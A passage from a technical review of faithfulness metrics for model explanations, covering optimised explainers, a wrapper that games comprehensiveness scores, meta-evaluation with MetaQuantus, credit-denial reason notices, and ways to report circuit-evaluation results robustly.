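A metric can stop being a good measure when people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah checked for this with metrics they hadn't optimised and with planted clues. They gave the training sentences random labels, then revealed each label by inserting words or sentences, or by swapping common words (for example, using "a" for one label and "the" for the other). A classifier trained on this data has to use the planted clues, so the test can measure what share of them an explanation ranks at the top.

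| Test | Optimised explainer | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target metric (higher is better) | 0.720 | 0.649 | 0.578 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | 25.2% | 28.1% | 36.1% |
| Correlation with one-at-a-time removal (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Planted words found, both labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Planted sentences found, both labels | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
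| Planted sentences found, one label only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Swapped words found, both labels | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The optimised explainer doesn't do very badly on any of these tests, so its lead on the target metric isn't merely due to a quirk of that metric. But that lead doesn't reliably carry over to the other tests. With planted answers, it wins clearly when only one label has planted sentences. Zhou and Shah explain that this case matches how the target metric works, because removing the planted sentence turns the text back into an ordinary example of the other label. When both labels have planted sentences, removing one doesn't produce an example of the other label, and LIME does better.

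A second concern is that the search might find words whose removal happens to change the model's output only in one particular context. To test this, Zhou and Shah added enough random noise to the rankings to reorder many words. The optimised explanations' scores worsened slightly faster than the others' on two metrics, one of them comprehensiveness, but were still the best on both. This suggests that the search overfits to the model only slightly, if at all, at least for this classifier.

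Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, apply the same idea to images. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of any image for a given classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The second network ranks the pixels, and the training program draws a random number $k$.
2. The program keeps the top $k$ pixels and fills in the rest with zeros, a blur or noise.
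3. It adjusts the second network so that the classifier becomes more confident in the class it chose for the full image.

Because $k$ is random, the average confidence over many steps estimates the area under the insertion curve, which is the quantity the metric measures.

Møller and colleagues scored Ra-NEM and eight other methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Ra-NEM had the highest average over four classifiers, at 0.494, and ranked first on three of them. But on VGG16, an older network, it came fifth with 0.395, behind RISE with 0.532. Training a method for a metric evidently doesn't guarantee that it will score best on that metric. They suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts its ranking in a single pass, while most of the other methods work on the classifier's output for each new image.

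They also tested whether Ra-NEM's advantage depends on the replacement. It beat RISE and integrated gradients with noise, zeros and blur, but its training had included all three. A more informative experiment used a version trained only with noise. On ConvNeXt, a more recent network, this version scored 0.465 in the standard test, which uses blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. The version trained on all three replacements scored 0.468, and the next-best method 0.44. So the advantage carried over to replacements that the training hadn't used.

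### Raising the score without touching the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness in a way that nobody would call an improvement. They kept the explanations and changed the model. A text without its rationale, which here was a tenth of the words, is easy to tell apart from a normal one. They trained a detector to recognise three kinds of input, and wrapped the original model in a program that responds to each kind differently:

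| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| A normal text | The original model's output |
| Only the rationale | Full confidence in the predicted label |
| Everything except the rationale | No confidence in the predicted label |

On normal film reviews, the wrapped model makes the same predictions as before, and the explanations are the same too. Comprehensiveness nevertheless rises enormously:

| Source of the rationale | Original model | Wrapped model |
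|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random words with the wrapper beat LIME without it. The wrapper also changes the order of the methods, and LIME falls from first place to third. Sufficiency improved much less, because the model was already 86% confident on average when it saw only the rationale. (The detector makes mistakes, and on two other datasets these lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 1.5 points.)

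The two models agree on every review that a person might submit. The wrapped model does lose all confidence when the rationale is missing, so its different score is arguably correct. This follows the reasoning of Hase and colleagues, who insist that a model's output on a strange input is still its output. But nobody would submit these mutilated reviews except to compute the metric, and a score that can go from 0.18 to 0.89 because of them is weak evidence of how the model handles real ones.

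Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a metric designed to catch rationales that work as a code for the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, to predict the label from the rationale alone. This model shouldn't be able to decode such rationales, so its accuracy should drop sharply. For each review, Hsia and colleagues selected the words most typical, in the training data, of the label the original model had predicted. These rationales use nothing from the original model except its final answer, so they can't show how it reached that answer. With ten such words, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate, compared with the original model's 92.5%. Hsia and colleagues count only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these rationales went undetected. With 100 words, the accuracies were almost equal.

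### When optimising a metric is legitimate

Hsia and colleagues themselves give the best defence of optimisation. They argue that improving a score within the rules isn't mere gaming, because the purpose of a benchmark is to inspire people to improve their scores. Researchers who tried to lower the error rate on ImageNet had to make real advances in computer vision. This defence holds only if a better score brings the improvement that people wanted from the benchmark.

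The wrapper fails this condition, since it improves the score without changing any explanation. A rule that the model must stay fixed would exclude it. Zhou and Shah's search and Ra-NEM would both satisfy that rule, and they did well on some tests they weren't built for, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the defence. For Zhou and Shah's search, though, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than "more faithful". It is better than LIME at finding words whose removal changes the output, but it isn't generally better at finding planted clues. Optimising for the first is reasonable if a user wants to know which words have that effect.

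Readers can also spot an optimised explainer more easily than a favourable setting. Møller and colleagues mention the optimisation in their title, so readers know to expect high insertion and deletion scores and to look at the other results. But readers who see that LRP scores best with a blur can't tell whether the researchers also tried uniform noise.

Ordinary development can also select for a favourable result. A team that tries ten versions of a method and keeps the one with the best deletion score has optimised for that score by hand, perhaps without realising it. If the paper presents only the final version, readers can't tell how much to discount the result.

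### Opportunity and practice

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that explanation metrics are open to both intentional and unintentional manipulation, and cite Wickstrøm and colleagues. But Wickstrøm and colleagues showed what a researcher could do, as did Hsia and colleagues. Neither group measured how often researchers report only the metrics or settings that favour their own methods. **The opportunity is well established, and the practice is not.**

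Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many articles cited Simmons and colleagues to suggest that the psychological literature has a high risk, or even a high rate, of false positives. In their simulation, a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility to study an effect that doesn't exist gets a false positive 61% of the time. But the rate in the published literature also depends on how many researchers do this and how many of the effects they study are real.

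Simmons and colleagues mention a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. A similar survey could ask developers of explanation methods how many metrics and baselines they tried and how many they reported.

Another approach would be to check whether methods rank higher in their inventors' papers than in independent tests, but a lower independent rank wouldn't always mean that the original result was selective. Petsiuk and colleagues ranked RISE first in 2018, on ResNet50 and VGG16. In Møller and colleagues' comparison, RISE came second and first on those two networks, but seventh out of nine on ConvNeXt and sixth out of eight on a vision transformer. Petsiuk and colleagues can't have left out the newer designs to make RISE look better, because those designs didn't exist when they ran their tests.

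## Is one metric right, or do they ask different questions?

Researchers agree that faithfulness metrics conflict, but not on why. The metrics may be bad at measuring a single quantity. Some may be better than others, in which case testing could show which to keep. Or they may test different claims about the model, so two metrics can give conflicting results that are both correct.

### Poor instruments for one quantity

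Critics of faithfulness metrics often reason as we would about two thermometers in the same room. If the readings differ by ten degrees, at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the temperature. Tomsett and colleagues' reliability tests follow the same reasoning, and the metrics did badly on them. Shanklin and colleagues quote pessimistic conclusions from later work, including that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

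The argument fits part of the evidence well. Stassin and colleagues found that a different replacement colour could reverse the order of about 40% of the pairs of methods under pixel flipping. The change of colour is unlikely to have made the explanations themselves more or less faithful.

Two different metrics can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the three-feature film review model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency preferred opposite rationales although every score was exact. Low agreement from image to image doesn't necessarily mean that a metric is inaccurate either. Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a rater of the explanation methods, but raters are supposed to judge the same thing, and each image is a different problem for the methods. If one method is better on frogs and another on trucks, an accurate metric will rank them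 differently on those images.

### Testing the tests

Even if the metrics are flawed, we can still try to find the better ones. One way is to measure diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a real explanation higher than a random one. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) developed another, MetaQuantus, in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They argue that we can't check a metric's accuracy without knowing the true explanation, but that we can check whether its scores stay steady under unimportant changes and shift under important ones.

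The procedure has three steps:

1. Score several explanation methods on a set of images.
2. Change the images or the network's weights. A minor change leaves the predicted class as it was, and a disruptive one alters it. For images, minor noise might be at most 0.001 per pixel, while disruptive noise goes up to 1.
3. Recompute the explanations and their scores, repeat this several times, and compare the results with the originals.

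The comparison produces four marks between 0 and 1:

| | Good result after a minor change | Good result after a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | similar distribution | different distribution |
| Ranks | each method keeps its rank | each explanation scores worse than before |

The average of the four is the metric's overall mark. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two of which measure faithfulness. These are the results for those two on three of the four datasets, with the last column showing how often a method would keep its rank by chance:

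| Dataset | Overall, faithfulness correlation | Overall, pixel flipping | Ranks kept, faithfulness correlation | Ranks kept, pixel flipping | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| MNIST | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Digits on photographs | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Pixel flipping does better than faithfulness correlation throughout. After changes too small to affect the prediction, faithfulness correlation kept the methods' ranks barely more often than chance. The cause seems more likely to be random sampling than the sensitivity to settings that Hedström and colleagues suggest, since the settings stayed the same in this test. Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets of pixels and random replacement values, so it might reorder the methods even if nothing changed.

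The overall mark is harder to interpret. To check their procedure, Hedström and colleagues built a fake metric that returns the same scores whatever the model, image or explanation. It gets full marks for steadiness and none for reactivity, which averages to 0.5, slightly above faithfulness correlation's 0.48 on ImageNet. Its lack of reactivity is obvious from the four separate marks but not from their average.

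The disruptive test also has a problem when it is applied to faithfulness. A metric does better on the test if its scores fall after the network is damaged, yet the explanations are recomputed for the damaged network and scored against it. A good method might explain the damaged network as faithfully as the intact one, in which case an accurate metric would give both explanations the same score and do worse on the test.

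Hedström and colleagues also compared the metrics' sets of four marks, and found that metrics of the same property tend to have similar sets. They contrast this with the low correlations in earlier work, including that of Tomsett and colleagues. But similar marks only mean that two metrics are about equally steady and reactive. They could still rank every pair of explanations in opposite orders. (The similarity also varied a lot within each group, and Hedström and colleagues call for more research.)

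Researchers can also retrain the model without the features that an explanation marks as important to see whether its accuracy falls, or plant a known clue in the training data to see whether explanations highlight it.

Hedström and colleagues say that a reliable metric need not be valid. A kitchen scale, for example, is reliable but doesn't measure temperature. Before testing how well a metric measures faithfulness, we need to know what it should be measuring.

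### One explanation, several possible claims

Shanklin and colleagues start from this question. By their formal definition, two metrics $F$ and $F'$ are rank-non-equivalent if there is some model score, some input and some pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output for which

$$e \succ_F e' \quad\text{and}\quad e' \succ_{F'} e,$$

where $e \succ_F e'$ means that $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful. Both preferences must be strict.

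One proof that no two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent uses a single model with four features. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and setting a feature to 0 removes it. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features remain, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

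The proof compares three attributions, and treats the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale:

| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

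Each of the three metrics ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution has an infidelity of 0 because it gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own. But its top two features are almost useless without the others, so it comes last on sufficiency. The model behaves normally, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The tester uses the same baseline for all three metrics, so the removal method causes none of the conflict.

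To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues describe every metric in three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment states which response counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right],$$

where $\nu$ is the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six of them look like this:

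| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations | small squared error in the predicted change | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random subsets replaced | predicted change paired with actual change | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | large fall in the score | mean |
| AOPC | top-ranked features removed in steps | large fall in the score | mean |
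| PGI | top-ranked features perturbed | large change in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | high remaining score | mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons, while PGI differs from AOPC in its assessment as well. For example, if altering the top-ranked feature raises the model score from 0.6 to 0.9, this lowers the explanation's AOPC because the feature was not supporting the output, but raises its PGI because the feature made a difference.

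Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. A faithful explanation has to be accurate, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a heatmap or a list of words doesn't supply one. The rationale "superb" could mean that the model's answer depends on that word or that the word is enough to produce the answer. An attribution could be a prediction of how much the score will change, a ranking of features, or just a way to pick out the top few. Which reading applies has to depend on how the explanation is used.

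Shanklin and colleagues consider two other accounts of the disagreement. The first is that researchers have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reject this for the eight metrics because all eight are calculated from the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. The second is that the metrics are imperfect measures of one agreed quantity. They reject this because each metric is an exact definition of a different quantity.

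Shanklin and colleagues' argument against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker than it looks. Their three-part form only covers metrics that compare model scores, so all the metrics it covers necessarily share that standard. The view that an explanation must match the model's internal computation is a rival concept, but it doesn't fit the form. Their conclusion covers only attributions and rationales, and they leave out tests that retrain the model.

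### Earlier versions of the idea

Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Miller and colleagues cite them and add that any interpretation is an approximation that misses something. A scale is more realistic than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful, but a single scale would still put any two explanations in one order. Rank non-equivalence means that there are several scales, which can order the same explanations differently.

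Shanklin and colleagues find a closer precedent in a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021). Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and propose to complete it by asking whether an explanation is faithful to the chain of causes that people take it to describe. Shanklin and colleagues agree that it matters what an explanation is taken to claim, and ask what would justify attributing one claim to it instead of another.

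In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, the choice depends on who will use the explanation. A loan applicant needs a short list of features with no false positives, so that changing those features changes the result. Someone vetting a risk model for a hospital may want a complete account and have time to read it.

Miller and colleagues similarly say that the ablation partly determines a circuit's task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to predict that a name comes next and select the right one, whereas under mean ablation it only has to select the name. Which circuit is correct depends on the intended task, and this is also true of the two circuits of the compiled Tracr model.

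Miller and colleagues think the form of a claim about a circuit should settle some choices about how to test it. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges at particular word positions, for example, the test should ablate edges at those positions. Miller and colleagues also warn that zeros can push a model far from its normal activations, so part of the difference between zero and mean ablation may come from damage to the model rather than from testing a broader task.

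### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their account on the notices of principal reasons that US lenders send to rejected applicants. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and no single method of choosing reasons is compulsory. (The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but these requirements remain.)

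The notices are mainly meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, by requiring them to explain their decisions, and to tell applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct an error in their records.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It works in three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
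2. Choose an approved reference profile, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between its score and the applicant's among the factors.
3. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and very small and very large groups get the most weight. A good notice names the factors whose replacement is associated with large improvements in the applicant's score. The choice of reference profile and the treatment of interactions therefore both need to be justified.

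The reference profile matters even in a model without interactions. Suppose each extra year of credit history lowers the log-odds of default by 0.2, and each extra ten percentage points of credit utilisation raises them by 0.3. The rejected applicant has three years of credit history and uses 90% of the available credit.

| Reference profile | Share due to short history | Share due to high utilisation | Main reason |
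|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: 4 years, 50% used | 0.2 | 1.2 | utilisation |
| Very strong: 15 years, 30% used | 2.4 | 1.8 | short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the approval line suits this setting. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and the applicant wants to know what was missing. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure permits such a reference, but their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

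The law alone doesn't settle this, because the other official example compares the applicant with all applicants. But the purpose of the notice favours the approval line.

How to treat interactions is still an open question. The earlier applicant's short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so each factor gets 2, less than the delinquency (3) or the recent inquiries (2.5). A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries, although correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of them. If that figure was a mistake in the applicant's file, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

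Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one would fix this case, but it gives no credit to two factors when either alone is enough to trigger a penalty. It can also count the same joint effect in full for both factors, whereas Shapley values divide it between them. The law requires the principal reasons, but neither the law nor the purposes of the notice provide a rule for dividing a joint effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of assessment and aggregation for future work.

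### Could this excuse any metric?

If every metric tests some claim, a researcher whose method wins on an odd metric can always say afterwards what claim it tests. Shanklin and colleagues limit this by setting formal conditions. The tester can't use the model's responses to pick the comparisons, the assessment must depend on the model's scores, a better assessment can't lower the total, and the explanation must affect the result. These conditions exclude a metric that only measures how closely an explanation resembles one by the metric's inventor.

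But some absurd metrics meet all the conditions, such as an inverted version of comprehensiveness that rewards rationales whose removal leaves the model's output unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that meeting the conditions is enough. A metric also needs a justification based on the setting in which people use the explanation.

In the credit case, this requirement counts against the 75th-percentile profile. It also reveals a problem with the bank's treatment of interactions that the method's mathematical properties don't resolve. A lender could defend either treatment, and could choose the one that produces more convenient reasons. This danger is greatest where the setting leaves the choice open. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that ambiguity in legal settings lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest.

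Most benchmarks give even less guidance on which metric to choose. When researchers rank heatmaps of ImageNet photographs, there is usually no law, applicant or decision to narrow the choice. They can say that a heatmap is meant to identify the pixels whose blurring lowers the model's score fastest, and nothing in the setting rules this out. The metric then tests a definite claim, but readers may have no reason to care about it.

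### When only the baseline changes

Disagreement between two baselines for the same metric is a harder case for this account. In the three-part form, the baseline belongs to the comparisons, so a grey patch and a blurred patch formally give two different specifications. If every change of baseline changed what was being measured, no choice of baseline could be a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this conclusion by allowing that in some settings the baseline is only part of the test.

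They don't say how to recognise those settings, but there are two reasonable checks. The first is whether a user would want both answers. A rejected applicant might want the answers for two reference profiles, but hardly anyone would want them for both grey and blur. The second is whether the answers converge when the test improves. Once Hase and colleagues had trained their models on incomplete texts, the different ways of removing words gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the earlier disagreement came from measurement error rather than from different questions.

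When the baseline is only part of the test, metrics with different baselines are trying to measure the same thing, so it makes sense to look for the best one. Reliability tests may not be enough to identify it. Hedström and colleagues tested 12 versions of faithfulness correlation on ImageNet, combining three kinds of replacement pixel (black, random or average) with four subset sizes. Average pixels with a subset size of 102 did best, but all 12 versions had similar overall scores.

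## What can researchers report so that scores can be trusted and compared?

When neither theory nor reliability tests identify one best setting, researchers can at least show how much their result depends on the setting they used. They can combine scores from many settings into one number, report the score for each setting separately, or compare a score with what chance or a weaker explanation would produce.

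### Averaging ranks over many settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues, who had shown how to search for a favourable setting, propose the Mean Resilience Rank (MRR) as a defence:

1. List the settings that other researchers would accept.
2. In each setting, rank the $M$ explanation methods from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest.
3. Divide each rank by $M$, then average over the settings.

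If $A$ is the set of settings and $R_m(a)$ is the rank of method $m$ in setting $a$, then

$$\text{MRR}(m) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

Their scores were areas under the deletion curve, so a low MRR is good. With three methods, one that always wins gets 0 and one that always loses gets 0.67. These are the published values:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
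|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Saliency comes last overall, although it had the best score in the typical setting on three of the four datasets.

Some of these numbers are inconsistent. The three ranks in any setting add up to 1 after the division (0, 1/3 and 2/3), so each column should also add up to 1, but the PneumoniaMNIST column adds up to 0.91. On FashionMNIST, LRP's ranks have a standard deviation of 0.00, which would mean that it came second in every setting, but it came third in the typical one. The table illustrates the procedure better than it shows which method is best.

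MRR makes it harder to favour a method by picking one setting, but researchers still choose which settings to include. On MNIST, saliency ranked first with uniform noise and second with a blur, while LRP ranked third with the noise and first with the blur. Averaged over those two settings, saliency leads with a score of 0.17 against LRP's 0.33 (lower is better). If the settings were uniform noise and three strengths of blur that all gave the same ranking, LRP would lead with 0.17 against saliency's 0.25. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen settings could make manipulation worse, that the computation grows quickly, and that the ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

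Averaging over different metrics is riskier than averaging over settings of one metric, because it assumes that the metrics measure the same thing. In the three-feature film review model, {C} scored best on comprehensiveness and {A} on sufficiency, so their average ranks are equal. This makes the two explanations look equally good, although the two words matter in different ways.

### Showing every setting

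Psychologists who faced the same problem proposed publishing all the defensible results. Steegen and colleagues (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) call their version specification-curve analysis. The researcher lists every reasonable combination of choices, runs them all, and plots the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. The researcher then tests whether the results as a whole are stronger than they would be if there were no effect.

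The two ACDC circuits for the docstring task are enough for a tiny example. Their published scores under three ablations give these distances from a perfect score of 1:

| Ablation | Smaller circuit | Larger circuit | Advantage of the smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010 | 0.271 | 0.261 |
| Resample | 0.134 | 0.082 | −0.052 |
| Optimal | 0.102 | 0.006 | −0.096 |

The larger circuit is closer to the model under two of the three ablations, so it has the better average rank. But the smaller circuit is so much closer under the third that it has the better average distance (0.082 against 0.120). The full list of results shows that the better circuit depends on the ablation, which either average alone would hide.

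For the final step, a researcher comparing two attribution methods could randomly swap their labels on each image, recompute the results for every setting, and repeat this many times. If the real results favoured one method more consistently than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test wouldn't show that the settings test a claim anyone cares about. And as with MRR, near-duplicate settings can dominate the plot.

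### Choosing the test first

An easier defence is for researchers to write down the metric, the baseline and the pass mark before computing any scores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) did something like this for one of their choices in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave the language model Pythia-410M long sequences of the letters B and C, then measured its preference between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was the right answer. They were looking for the attention heads that made this preference shift when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 out of 200.

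They scored a set of heads on removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when they ablate the heads. Recovery is how closely they can reproduce the shift by giving the heads their average activations from the other letter count. A set passed if removal was at least 0.85 and recovery at least 0.70.

To test whether the same heads also mattered for other word pairs, they drew 256 pairs at random before measuring the model's responses, and kept the pairs with weak effects in the results. Testing each pair with four letter orderings gave 1,024 cases, and the heads passed in only 6.0% of them. A few hand-picked pairs could easily have made the result look better.

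Fixing the test in advance stops researchers from choosing it by its result, but it can also commit them to a bad test. A researcher who realises that her planned baseline doesn't suit her images should switch, and report both results and the reason. Fixing the test also doesn't undo selection that happened earlier, while the team was developing its method on the same metric.

### Controls that should lose

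A score is easier to interpret next to the score of an explanation that should score poorly. For heatmaps, researchers can score baselines such as random noise or the output of an edge detector with the same metric and settings, and report the results in the same table as those of the real methods.

A fair control for a set of network components has the same number of components, taken from the same layers. Li and colleagues chose eight attention heads using only letter sequences, then tested them on a second task, in which the model read 16 short reports and answered whether more of them supported one state (such as "open") than another ("closed"). Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

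Random sets are still easy opponents for a set that won a long search, because a search can find something that looks good even in noise. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the whole search on data in which they had randomly swapped the labels for many Bs and few Bs within each pair of prompts. If $c$ of the $B$ shuffled searches do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

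None of the 99 shuffled searches did as well, so $p$ was 0.01, the lowest value that 99 trials allow. This test was possible only for randomly ordered letters, because the other three orderings produce a single prompt for each letter count, and repeating one prompt adds no evidence.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into tests with explicit null hypotheses. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

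- **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after the researchers ablate the circuit, the scores of what is left are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** every edge matters. Removing an edge from the circuit should change the score more than removing an irrelevant one, so the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from those for comparison.

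The tests were applied to six published circuits. The induction circuit in the table continues a pattern from earlier in the input text. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
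| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs have known circuits, so their passes are a useful check on the tests. The failures are less informative about how far a circuit is from ideal. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one with huge errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't contradict the ideal, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

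Two other tests, which are more flexible, compare the circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The IOI and later-year circuits passed against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary despite failing all three strict tests. They do contain surplus edges, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the later-year circuit's without much effect on faithfulness.

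The partial necessity test checks whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one. Its results also depended on the choice of ablation. When the replacement activations came from a similar prompt, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating only the IOI circuit or only the later-year circuit. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit by. A p-value can account for random variation, but it doesn't correct for the ablation method's effect on the score.

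### Repeating the measurement with other replacements

Li and colleagues checked this dependence directly. They kept each set of heads fixed and measured it again under eight combinations of replacement values. For removal, they used zeros, averages or activations from other prompts. For recovery, they used five kinds of replacement:

- the average over prompts with the other letter count
- the activations from the matching prompt with the other count
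- the activations of all the heads from one randomly chosen prompt
- the activations of each head from a different random prompt
- artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones

They reported the lowest scores that any combination produced:

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
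| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every set of heads had a substantial effect under every replacement, but no set's removal score stayed above the pass mark of 0.85. Claiming that these heads influence the preference is therefore safer than claiming that they account for at least 85% of it.

The lowest score is worth reporting because researchers can't improve it by leaving out an unfavorable result. But readers can't tell from it which replacement was the worst or whether the other scores were close. The eight combinations contain only three different removal tests, since five of them use zeros. Because the rest of the model keeps running, neither score shows that the heads could perform the task alone.

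The study also found a trade-off between removal and recovery that a single combined score would hide, which is a reason to publish the two scores separately. When the search for heads rewarded only removal, the selected sets averaged 0.890 on removal and 0.645 on recovery. When it rewarded only recovery, they averaged 0.725 on removal and 0.895 on recovery.

### Spread and worst cases

To show what an average hides, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also report the upper end of the distribution. For each of three tasks, they combined 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, and computed the KL divergence between circuit and model for all million pairs:

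| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The later-year circuit had the mildest failures. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely output matched the model's. Those pairs were also predictable. They combined a late year such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, with a replacement prompt containing 01, which allows nearly any answer.

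The other two circuits failed in more informative ways. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the normal prompt didn't contain it. Researchers could use such cases to look for components missing from the circuit.

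The largest value can only grow as the tester samples more pairs, so two maxima are comparable only if the samples are the same size. A high percentile is more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso work out how many samples it needs. To get an upper bound on the 99th percentile, the tester can use the 99.5th percentile of the sample. With 1,049 independent pairs, this bound holds with 95% probability. For the 99.9th percentile, a similar bound that holds with 99.9% probability takes 31,236 pairs. (Their own million pairs reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so they count them cautiously as 1,000 independent samples.)

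These figures also depend on the replacement prompts. In the original IOI data, the normal and replacement prompts differed only in the names. Here the objects and places could differ too, which may make the test harsher. Researchers need to report the same settings for a worst-case score as for an average.

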